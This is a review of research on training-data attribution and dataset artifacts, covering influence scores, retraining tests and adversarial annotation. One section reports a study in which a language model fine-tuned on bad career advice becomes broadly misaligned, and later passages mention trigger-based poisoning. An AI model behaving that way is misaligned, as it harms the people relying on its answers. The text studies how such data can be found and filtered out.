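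Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a small user study to test whether other people could find artifacts. They planted words in film reviews so that certain adjectives, first names or pronouns predicted the label in the training data but not in the test data. Nine graduate students in machine learning and language processing each did three tasks, each with a different method and type of artifact. They saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified, could try their own inputs on it, and had to name the artifacts.

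| What the students saw | Artifacts identified correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole influential examples | 3.7% | 8.0 minutes |
| Highlighted words in the review | 31.6% | 8.2 minutes |
| Highlighted words in influential examples | 47.0% | 10.1 minutes |

Strikingly, most of the nine students gave up early when they had only whole influential examples. Nine people are too few to put much trust in the difference between 32 and 47 percent. The task was also easier than real discovery, because the students knew there was an artifact and that it consisted of particular words.

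A larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), varied what people knew in advance. The researchers trained image classifiers on data in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background indicated one class. They counted a model as defective only if adding the cue to images of other classes made the model predict the class it indicated more than 85 percent of the time.

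Adebayo and colleagues found that influence estimates could confirm a known cue. When they explained a prediction for an image that contained the cue, the top-ranked training images contained it more often for defective models than for sound ones. For images without the cue, they compared how often the top-ranked training images shared the image's class, and found no significant difference between defective and sound models. Someone who didn't already know about the hospital tag would have no reason to pick an image that had one.

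Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible misleading cues, but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Defective model, not told | Defective model, told |
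|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Participants who saw influential images gave a median rating of 3 in every condition. They rated the defective model lower than people who saw no explanation did, but they were just as doubtful about the sound model. Only people who knew about possible cues and saw a score for each named concept, which could include the cue itself, clearly rejected the defective model. The result may not carry over to text, because the cues were planted and the data were images. But a reviewer might find an overlap pattern across thousands of sentence pairs even harder to see than a tag on a photograph.

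*When more precision is worse* (2026) provides similar evidence, although the explanations it studied did not involve influential examples. Participants did not seem to care whether an explanation suggested that an image classifier had used the background of the scene. People may therefore overlook a shortcut, or see nothing wrong with it, even when an explanation points to it.

Ravuru and Srivastava looked for artifacts with a method that needs neither influence estimates nor a challenge set. They showed a language model 5,000 MNLI examples without labels and asked it to propose surface patterns, each written as short code that tests whether a sentence pair has the pattern. They kept the patterns that predicted a label in one part of the data and again in another. To test whether a trained model used a pattern, they had a language model remove it from sentence pairs without changing the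 correct answer, then measured the change in the trained model's prediction.

The ten patterns that passed the statistical filter included negation and three forms of word overlap. BERT used nine of the ten and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the pattern with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it was strongly associated with one label (an odds ratio of 10). This supports Han and colleagues' caution, because a pattern can be common in the data without the model relying on it.

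However, MNLI is an easy test of discovering artifacts, because researchers had been publishing on its artifacts for years and the language model that proposed the patterns may well have been trained on that work. Short pieces of code also can't capture artifacts of topic or style. Ravuru and Srivastava removed several patterns at once when they occurred together, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of any one of them.

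### Influence by annotator

Another way to start without a suspected pattern is to group the training examples by who wrote them, since many artifacts come from workers' habits. Influence scores make this easy, because the predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of the predicted effects of removing each of its examples.

The sum of the individual influence estimates could be badly wrong for a group, since the formula assumes a small change. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested it on five datasets with simple linear classifiers, removing groups of between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training data. The predicted effects were often much too small, but they ranked the groups well, and their rank correlations with the true effects were between 0.89 and 0.99. They also showed that the ranking need not be accurate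 in general, and constructed an artificial case in which the predicted effect and an estimate of the true effect can have opposite signs.

Koh and colleagues then calculated each MNLI worker's influence on the test loss. The number of pairs a worker had written did not predict that influence. It is unclear whether the most prolific worker, who wrote about 35,000 pairs, helped or harmed the model. The researchers describe this worker's influence as negative, which by their definition predicts a lower test loss after removal, but they also report that performance got worse when they removed the worker's pairs and retrained.

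Workers whose examples improved performance on some genres of test data lowered it on others, so a manager who chose workers by these scores would choose differently with a different test set. The classifier ignored word order and was only 50 percent accurate on a three-label task, which makes it a poor guide to which workers would help a stronger model. The test pairs also came from the same collection process as the training pairs, so a worker who shared the common habits could easily look helpful.

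## Experiments that remove the flagged examples and retrain

When nobody knows which training examples are bad, researchers can test an influence score by removing the flagged examples and retraining. If those examples were harmful, the validation loss should fall. Finding planted errors, such as flipped labels, shows that a ranking can pick out wrong labels, but it doesn't show how much those labels were hurting the model.

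A fair test needs a control, because training on fewer examples can change a model whichever ones are missing. The usual control removes the same number of examples at random. Both the test and the control need several training runs, because the starting parameters and data order are random and make results vary. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of half a point across runs. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a one-point gain could easily be luck. Averaging 12 runs on each side reduces this to about 0.2 points.

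Even after many runs, it can be unclear which example to remove. In a case from *f-INE*, deleting one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while deleting another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The average gain is the same, but someone who will retrain once can count on a gain only from the first deletion, while someone who will train many models and keep the best should prefer the second. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore try to predict how the data affect the whole spread of outcomes over training runs.

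*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) is a good example of how to design these experiments, although its method doesn't use influence estimates. Removing the flagged examples and retraining raised test accuracy in all 22 settings with noisy labels, by 11.5 points on average. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points. On clean labels, the method removed at most 1.2 percent of the data, and accuracy hardly changed.

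### Keeping only the helpful examples

Kocijan and Bowman (2020) reported the best-known failure of influence scores in a retraining test. Developers who have little data for a task often train a language model on a related task first, and they suspected that some of the related task's examples don't help. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI and estimated each pair's influence on the loss on MNLI validation data. Then they retrained the model on subsets of SNLI chosen by score.

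Keeping only the helpful pairs, about 40 percent of SNLI, sharply lowered accuracy on the MNLI validation set. Keeping only the harmful pairs lowered it by a similar amount. Training on pairs from the middle of the ranking worked about as well as training on a random selection, or slightly better. Kocijan and Bowman also tried the best and worst 25, 50 and 75 percent, and no subset did better than the full training set. Searching for training settings that suited the filtered data made little or no difference.

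An unrepresentative validation set can't explain this, because the same MNLI examples served both to choose the pairs and to test the result. If anything, reusing them should have made the filter look better than it was.

The influence scores must have captured some real difference between the pairs, because both ends of the ranking did much worse than a random selection. As Kocijan and Bowman point out, if the scores were pure noise, selecting by score would be the same as selecting at random. Estimation error may still have contributed to the poor results, since RoBERTa is a large network and the influence formula rests on assumptions that such networks violate. Kocijan and Bowman also mention that a lower validation loss does not always mean higher accuracy, because a model can lower its loss by becoming less confident in its mistakes without getting any more answers right. That could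 explain why accuracy failed to rise, but it hardly explains why accuracy fell so far.

A more promising explanation is that filtering can fail even when every influence score is correct, because a score describes the effect of a small change to the full training set, and removing 60 percent of the data is a large change. Suppose a model estimates a value by averaging nine measurements, 1 to 9, and the trusted validation value is 4.5. The estimate is 5, which is slightly too high, so every measurement above 5 gets a harmful score and every measurement below 5 gets a helpful one. These scores are all correct, since deleting any one of 6, 7, 8 or 9 lowers the validation loss.

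| Measurements kept | Estimate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 5 | 0.125 |
| All except the 9 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Only the helpful ones (1 to 4) | 2.5 | 2 |
| Only the harmful ones (6 to 9) | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| The middle three (4 to 6) | 5 | 0.125 |
| Four at random | varies | 0.65 on average |

Removing the most harmful measurement corrects the estimate, but removing all the harmful ones moves it far past the correct value. Selecting measurements from either end of the ranking works worse than selecting at random, and selecting from the middle works better, much as in the experiment.

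Something similar could happen with sentence pairs. If a model trained on SNLI answers "neutral" slightly too rarely on MNLI, neutral pairs will tend to look helpful and the others harmful. A training set of only helpful pairs would have far too many neutral ones. Kocijan and Bowman looked through the filtered data and saw no obvious pattern, so any imbalance was probably subtler. Even their mildest filter removed a quarter of SNLI, well over 100,000 pairs, so we can learn little from the experiment about removing only the worst few hundred.

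### Bad advice that makes a model broadly harmful

A much more successful test concerns emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in general. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked it 44 questions, many unrelated to careers, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model rated ten answers to each question from 0 to 9 for how well they fitted human values, and answers that scored below 3 counted as misaligned. The training raised the share of misaligned answers from under 5 percent to about 45 percent.

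They computed the validation gradient from the model's own answers to these questions, weighting each answer by how far its rating was from the average for that question. Good and bad answers therefore counted in opposite directions, which removes features that all the answers share, such as being in English. The most harmful training examples are then the ones that should most increase misalignment.

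| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All the bad advice | about 45% |
| Without a random 20% | almost unchanged |
| Without the most harmful 20%, by influence | about 40% |
| Without the least harmful 20%, by influence | almost 55% |

Twelve models were trained for each filter, one for each combination of four starting points and three data orders. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps the same barely changed the results, so shorter training doesn't explain them. Rankings by training loss or example length had little or no predictive value.

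The scores were also informative away from the extremes. When Paulo and colleagues split the ranking into ten equal parts and trained on one part at a time, misalignment generally rose with the score. Training on the top tenth gave about 20 percentage points more misalignment than training on a random tenth, and the bottom tenth gave about 20 points less. But a model trained without the worst fifth of the data still gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time. All the examples were bad advice, so removing some of them can't make the dataset safe.

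The scores may have worked here after failing on SNLI partly because the goals differ, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. Accuracy on NLI depends on a balance among the labels and kinds of sentence, and a filter can push that balance too far. Misalignment should be reduced as much as possible, so removing examples that increase it can't overshoot in the same way. Paulo and colleagues also removed a smaller share of the data in their main test.

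A further experiment shows that finding bad examples differs from finding the ones that matter most. Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts and compared influence with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. WildGuard had an AUC of 0.9998 for telling bad advice from good, against 0.9171 for influence. Yet removing the top fifth of examples by influence reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top fifth. AUC doesn't depend on how a method ranks the bad examples against each other. Bad advice made up all of WildGuard's top fifth and about 96 percent of influence's, but the examples that influence picked contributed more to misalignment.

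The choice of validation questions mattered little. Rankings from 22 of the 44 questions worked about as well as rankings from all of them. Paulo and colleagues also divided the questions into three kinds (everyday personal advice, the model's persona and worldview, and safety). A ranking from one kind still worked on the other two, though a ranking from the same kind worked slightly better. This suggests that a small validation set may be enough, although all 44 questions measured one broad tendency.

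Scores from one model were less useful for another. The rank correlation between scores from different runs of the same model was 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, it was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from Llama or Qwen models had some effect, but generally less than using OLMo's own scores. A list of harmful examples therefore depends partly on the model that produced it, and a reviewer can't safely reuse it for a different one.

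### Smaller gains elsewhere

Other attempts to clean data this way have had modest results. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) used influence scores to choose which examples to remove from a reward model's training data. Removing 10 percent of the examples worked best, improving accuracy by 1.5 percent over training on all of them. That gain was not statistically significant, though influence scores did better than the other pruning methods when 10 percent was removed.

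*IF-GUIDE* (2025) reports similarly disappointing results for toxic text. Removing up to 10 percent of the training documents, chosen by their influence on toxic outputs, reduced the toxicity of a small language model trained from scratch by at most 10 percent. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33 percent but made the model noticeably less fluent and accurate.

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trace this failure partly to scoring whole documents. A document could score high because it contained toxic passages, but also because it shared common function words with the toxic examples or had a few odd words in otherwise harmless text. IF-GUIDE subtracts the influence on non-toxic examples and then discourages the model from learning roughly 2 percent of the tokens. This reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of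 fluency. Scoring single words also helped in Jain, Wallace and colleagues' work on named-entity tagging, where it exposed an artifact that whole-text scores had hidden.

### Are the scores fragile in deep networks?

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) also compared individual influence scores with the effect of removing single examples, using networks of increasing size. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a middling loss. They took the 40 training images with the most influence on each test image, removed them one at a time, trained for a little longer, and compared the results with the estimates. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

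| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, middling loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, middling loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The quality of the estimates depended on the test image. For the small network, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across a set of high-loss test images. A validation set therefore affects how accurate the scores are as well as which examples they favor. The estimates were also generally worse for larger networks. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15.

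The ImageNet figure may reflect a flaw in the test more than errors in the estimates. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph. They suggest measuring the effect of groups of examples instead.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argue that the testing procedure may have caused much of the apparent fragility. Basu and colleagues had also reported that estimates got worse in deeper and wider networks on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers. Epifano and colleagues repeated that experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of depth or width. They also question the shortcut of continuing training from the trained parameters instead of retraining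 from scratch. For a network trained on MNIST, the test loss fluctuated during this extra training, which suggests the model had left the minimum where the formula applies.

They also object to rank correlation because it can be high even when the predicted changes in loss are badly wrong. This matters less to a reviewer who uses only the order of the list. Their reply doesn't show that influence estimates work in large networks, since in their own tests on larger datasets, agreement still fell sharply as the networks grew.

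*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* offers a different defense. It divides the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Three of them account for most of it:

- retraining from a random start can reach a different solution from adjusting the finished model
- damping keeps the estimated parameters close to the original ones
- a model that had not finished training keeps improving when it trains again, whatever the researcher removed

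The other two errors come from the linear approximation and from solving for H⁻¹v approximately. In most networks they were at least ten times smaller. So the calculation is fairly accurate for a small adjustment to the finished model, but that may not help someone who plans to delete examples and retrain from scratch.

### Scores that change from run to run

Deleting an example because of a single training run makes little sense if the example looks harmful in that run and helpful in the next. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how well scores agree between runs, using small networks trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, or the letter A from B. They scored the training images with two models that differed only in random initialization and data order, and correlated the two sets of scores. They then repeated the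 comparison with each set of scores averaged over 20 models.

| Method | Digits, single models | Digits, averages of 20 | Letters, single models | Letters, averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one example and retraining | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| TracIn | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

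Influence functions were almost completely unstable, and averaging did not help. Even measuring influence directly, by removing an image and retraining, was unreliable, so it is a poor standard for judging other methods. The task may have contributed to this. The classifiers were 95 to 100 percent accurate, so removing one of about a thousand images probably had almost no real effect, and random variation would account for most of the measured change.

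A method with more stable results can still be worse at finding problematic examples. Cosine similarity and two other simple methods were the least sensitive to the random start, but they did worse overall than averaged TracIn at finding images that Karthikeyan K and Søgaard had poisoned with a hidden trigger.

Karthikeyan K and Søgaard think instability easily explains Kocijan and Bowman's failure, since the examples that mattered to the old model may not matter to a new one. This explanation seems incomplete, because unstable scores should make a filter about as good as random selection, and Kocijan and Bowman's filters were much worse.

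### Removing examples that hurt the worst-off group

Retraining can also show whether a better choice of validation examples fixes a model's reliance on an artifact. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) looked for training examples that hurt performance on the group where a model does worst. One of their four datasets was MNLI, with sentence pairs grouped by label and by whether they contain a negation word. Models that associate "not" with contradiction do badly on some of these groups.

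Their method, D3M, calculates an average score for each validation group, then combines the averages with weights that grow with the group's loss:

weight of group g = exp(loss of g) / sum of exp(loss) over all groups.

The size of a group doesn't affect its weight. The earlier hypothetical sentence pair scores −0.2 on validation examples that fit an artifact and +0.6 on those that break it, so it looks helpful when breaking examples are rare. If the model's loss is 0.2 on the fitting group and 1.2 on the breaking group, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73, the combined score is +0.38, and the pair looks harmful.

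Jain and colleagues removed every training example with a harmful combined score and retrained. They estimated influence with TRAK, a gradient method that compresses gradients and averages over many models (100 here), which should reduce the instability described above.

| Dataset and misleading cue | Worst-group accuracy, all data | After D3M |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, young or old (gender) | 56.7% | 75.6% |
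| Faces, blond or not (gender) | 45.9% | 90.0% |
| Land birds and water birds | 57.9% | 87.2% |
| MNLI (negation words) | 67.2% | 76.0% |

On MNLI, average accuracy across the groups stayed about the same. The best method that also needed group labels for the training data reached 77.7 percent in the worst group. For the age task, Jain and colleagues found that D3M improved worst-group accuracy more efficiently than removing random examples or balancing the groups. Balancing would have discarded 30,000 of the 50,000 faces, while D3M needed to remove only about 10,000. Many faces in the subgroups with the most harmful scores had wrong labels, such as gray hair recorded as blond.

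These are the clearest gains from removing data that contribute to a known artifact. They depend on group labels for the validation set, so someone must already have identified the artifact. Jain and colleagues also tried to do without those labels by splitting the validation examples into two groups along the direction in which their influence scores varied most. This reached 75.0 percent on MNLI, but there they picked the direction by looking for one that separated pairs with and without negation, which also requires knowing the artifact in advance.

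### When the model generates its own training data

In online reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, called rollouts, and learns from the rewards it gets for them. It then produces new rollouts with its updated parameters, so removing one rollout also changes the data that the model trains on later.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used rewards to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce the made-up word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained "frobnitz". In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining lowered the rate of the behavior by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of random rollouts did not change it. The behavior therefore had a cause in the data that a good method could have found.

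About 40 percent of the rollouts that the gradient methods ranked highest were true causes of the behavior, compared with 9 percent by chance. But ranking by gradient size alone, without reference to the behavior, did as well or better in two of the three runs. The bonus made rewards vary within a batch, which produced larger updates, so gradient size showed which training steps the model had learned from. No method could identify which rollouts within those steps were responsible, partly because all the rollouts in a step shared one gradient.

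Nautiyal then scored each rollout separately and adjusted for its fluency. In one run, gradient direction distinguished rollouts with the behavior from those without it, at an AUC of 0.624. On a fresh set of rollouts from the same model, the AUC was 0.526, indistinguishable from guessing.

The validation example also had to show the behavior in a natural context. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the trigger word with two targets. The cosine similarity was between 0.11 and 0.30 in all three runs when the target came from real responses containing the word, but close to zero or negative when Nautiyal had placed the word at the start of a reply. Influence estimates can therefore flag the wrong training data even when a handwritten validation example contains the right behavior.

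Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *RL-IF*. In a simulated lunar-landing task, some experiences looked harmful within one round of training but helped in the long run. The authors' method follows an experience's effect through later rounds. On two simulated walking tasks, its predictions had rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.22 with the measured effects of removing data and retraining, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. These correlations are weak, but filtering with the method sped up training and improved the final result, including when training a language model to be less toxic.

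## Studies of whether annotators can write adversarial challenge sets

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues suggested that annotators might be able to write the validation examples that expose an artifact. Research on adversarial data collection gives some idea of what those annotators would produce. In these studies, people write examples while they watch a model's answers, and they usually earn a bonus when the model gets one wrong. Most of the studies aimed to build harder tests or better training data and did not use influence scores.

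### Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers write hypotheses that a live model would mislabel. A worker saw a short passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis to fit that label, and then saw the model's probability for each label. If the model predicted the wrong label, the worker explained why it might have failed and was done. Otherwise the worker tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later ones. In one case, the passage mentioned a journalist's assassination, and the worker wrote that another person "laid waste to" the journalist. The right label is entailment, but the model predicted neutral.

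Two other people then checked each hypothesis that had fooled the model, and a third settled any disagreement. If the checkers agreed on a different label from the writer's, the example went into the training data with the new label. If they could not agree, Nie and colleagues discarded the example. The test sets contain only examples for which the checkers confirmed the writer's label.

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model for the next round's workers to beat. The first round used BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI. The second and third rounds used groups of RoBERTa models also trained on the examples from earlier rounds. The passages came from Wikipedia in the first two rounds, and the third round added news, fiction, speech and instructions.

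| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the dataset | 18,946 | 47,460 | 102,859 |
| Model disagreed with the writer | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Model disagreed and checkers confirmed the writer's label | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Apparent successes that checkers did not confirm | 38% | 51% | 51% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Test accuracy of RoBERTa trained on all rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

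Random guessing would score 33 percent on these tests. The accuracy figures are for a 2019 model, and current models are far stronger, so the figures don't show how hard the tests are now.

Checkers failed to confirm about half of the apparent successes in the later rounds, and this share should tend to rise as models improve. Suppose 5 percent of hypotheses have a wrong or debatable label, and the model disagrees with the writer on 90 percent of those. If the model gets 10 percent of the sound hypotheses wrong, 32 percent of the apparent successes are bad examples, and this rises to 61 percent if it gets only 3 percent wrong. Anyone who collects examples against a strong model without checking them could therefore end up with mostly bad ones.

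Checking seems to have removed most of these. An expert read 500 of the confirmed examples from each round and found an ambiguous hypothesis or a debatable label in only 3 to 4 percent. Agreement among the writer and the first two checkers (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.68 to 0.72 for the confirmed examples, about the same as the 0.70 reported for SNLI.

### A randomized comparison with ordinary writing

Adversarial NLI had no control group, so it can't be used to measure how much trying to fool a model changes what people write. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues measured this with an experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). The experiment took seven months, cost about $50,000 and involved 984 crowdworkers, of whom 741 wrote questions. The researchers randomly assigned the writers to fool BERT, to fool a similar model, ELECTRA, or to write questions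 with no model present. All three groups used the same passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers received $0.75 for five questions, plus $0.15 for each one that fooled the model.

Trying to fool BERT led workers to write questions that were only slightly harder for it. Scored by how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones, BERT got 80.5 on its usual validation questions, 49.1 on the control group's questions, and 45.2 on a random sample of questions from the workers trying to fool it. Most of the drop therefore came from using questions by new writers. Kaushik and colleagues took both samples from passages where at least one question had fooled BERT, which probably exaggerates the difference between the groups.

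They also trained models on about 11,300 questions of each kind. On three older adversarial test sets, RoBERTa's exact-match score was 6 to 10 percentage points higher after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. But on 9 of 12 other datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on the ordinary questions, often by more than 10 points. DROP, which was also collected adversarially, was one of the few datasets on which adversarial questions often helped.

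The kinds of question also changed. The table counts the first words of 1,130 held-out questions from each group.

| First word | Ordinary questions | Written to fool BERT | Actually fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

Kaushik and colleagues think workers stopped writing questions about people and dates when they noticed that BERT answered them well. A set written this way concentrates on a model's weak points, which could be useful in a validation set, but the model's average result on it no longer reflects ordinary use.

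### Twenty rounds

One round of adversarial writing may be too little to show its benefits. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds, which was feasible because they used only ten passages, all from old books. In each round, three separate groups of crowdworkers wrote 550 hypotheses each, and other workers checked the labels. One group wrote with no model, one against a fixed RoBERTa model, and one against a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

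Eight experts, three of the study's authors and five other researchers, wrote 1,000 test examples without a model. The team dropped 21 on which too few crowdworkers chose the right label. Training on ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on examples written against the updated model made 26 percent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data and reached 84.4 percent accuracy, compared with 93.2 percent for people.

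| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that passed the label check, out of 11,000 | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Accuracy of a different model (ALBERT) after training on them | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| Different two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share of the most common label | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |

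Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but the adversarial examples were more varied and also helped ALBERT, a model that no worker had tried to fool. The label check removed 37 percent of the hypotheses written against the updated model and 30 percent of the ordinary ones, so crowdsourcing in general accounts for most of the discarded hypotheses.

The advantage was limited to the ten passages. Models trained on any of the three datasets did about as well as the starting model on MNLI and on HANS, the challenge set for the word-overlap shortcut.

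### Artifacts in adversarial data

A common objection is that people who try to fool a model repeat a few tricks and so create new artifacts. The results from Wallace and colleagues partly support this. A model given only the hypothesis was less accurate on the adversarial data, but always guessing the most common label would have been less accurate too. The model beat that guess by 17 percentage points on the ordinary data and by 15 points on the data from the updated model, so adversarial writing removed little of this artifact.

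In Adversarial NLI, writers avoided the old artifacts but introduced others. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone. It scored between 29 and 33 percent on the three test sets, no better than chance, when the training data came from SNLI and MNLI, but between 42 and 51 percent when it came from Adversarial NLI itself. Some of the new artifacts may be individual writing habits. The full RoBERTa model was 53.7 percent accurate on the whole test set and 49.7 percent accurate on examples by workers who had contributed no training data, though Nie and colleagues consider this difference negligible.

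Updating the model seems to push writers toward new tricks. In the first round, 38 percent of the confirmed examples that an expert inspected depended on numbers, often dates and ages, but by the third round only 10 percent did. The change in passages may explain some of the drop, because Wikipedia articles often begin with dates.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give a mathematical reason to expect artifacts whenever people write examples. They argue that in a language-understanding task, no single word should predict the label by itself. "Amazing" is common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader judges the whole sentence, which may be sarcastic. With two labels, each word should therefore appear equally often with both.

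In their model of human bias, a writer thinks of an unbiased example. If it pairs a certain word with the label that feels wrong for it, the writer rejects the example with probability r and thinks of another. Out of 200 candidates containing the word, 100 for each label, the writer keeps all 100 with the favored label and 100(1 − r) of the others. The favored label's share is then

100 / [100 + 100(1 − r)] = 1/(2 − r).

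If the writer rejects half of the awkward examples, the word appears with its favored label 67 percent of the time. A larger dataset from the same writers has the same bias but makes it easier to detect. A word that appears with one label 52 percent of the time is 0.4 standard errors from an even split after 100 uses and 4 standard errors after 10,000. When the researchers applied this test to SNLI, they found many more biased words than earlier studies had, including "for" and "to". Using more writers helps when their biases differ, but a habit that most of them share, such as contradicting a sentence by negating it, doesn't average out.

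### Contrast sets

People can also edit existing examples instead of writing new ones. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to test examples, usually edits that change the right answer. For instance, one sentence describes an astronaut who followed a normal progression "once" NASA picked her. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events but leaves almost every other word in place. The edited example keeps most of the original's artifacts but has a different label, so a model that relies on those artifacts will get one of the two wrong.

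The editors were researchers who knew the task well, and in most cases they had made the original dataset. They covered ten datasets, four of which appear below. A contrast set is an original example together with its edited versions. The last column gives the share of contrast sets in which the model got every example right.

| Dataset | Score on original test | Score on edited examples | Whole sets right |
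|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |
| NLVR2 (sentences about pairs of images) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |

The edited examples were not much harder for people. On four datasets, researchers who had not written the edits tested themselves on at least 100 original and 100 edited examples. They scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited ones. On IMDb, the only one of the four in the table above, people scored 0.4 points lower and the model scored 9.6 points lower.

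The editors worked without seeing a model's answers, because Gardner and colleagues worried that the answers would bias the edits toward that model's quirks. The researchers also note that a contrast set can reveal a shortcut but can't show that a model uses none, since no editor can write every nearby example.

Edits can introduce biases of their own. Suppose a word appears with a positive label in a share q of the original examples, and an edit that leaves the word in place flips the label with probability s. The positive share among the edited examples is

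q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s.

If q is 80 percent and no edits flip the label, the share stays at 80 percent. If every edit flips it, the share falls to 20 percent, an equally strong bias in the other direction. The share is 50 percent only if half the edits flip the label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues prove a more general version that allows edits to add or remove the word. In that version, the bias disappears only when the label flips half the time, unless the data were already unbiased or the edits change every feature. The proof assumes that edits to different words are independent, an assumption they admit is unrealistic for human editors.

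They compared two of the contrast sets, BoolQ and IMDb. For the median word, edits to BoolQ questions flipped the label 43 percent of the time, and almost every word in the edited questions had an association with the label within the range expected by chance. In IMDb, every edit flipped the label, and the edited reviews were about as biased as the originals. These results fit the theory, but with 339 edited BoolQ examples, the test could detect only fairly strong biases.

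The bias matters less when a test includes both the original and edited version of each example. If the word is in both versions and the label always flips, a model that relied on that word alone would get exactly half of the examples right.

### Experts and crowdworkers

Gardner and colleagues prefer experts because it is hard to explain to crowdworkers which abilities a dataset should test. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* They first tried crowdworkers, who often wrote ambiguous questions such as "Who led the final siege of Constantinople?" They then recruited experienced trivia writers, who saw answers from several small models as they typed, with the words that influenced those answers highlighted.

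Questions written by experts also need checking. Of the 399 questions the trivia writers produced, 182 remained in the final set, AdvQA, after editing, filtering and objections from expert players in a live tournament.

Experts may be no slower than crowdworkers at writing challenge examples. Most edits for contrast sets took one to three minutes each, or roughly 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 examples, although edits for grammatical parsing took about 15 minutes each. In Adversarial NLI, crowdworkers took 4.7 minutes on average to produce a confirmed example. However, experts cost more per hour, and their task was different because they edited finished examples and didn't have to fool a model.

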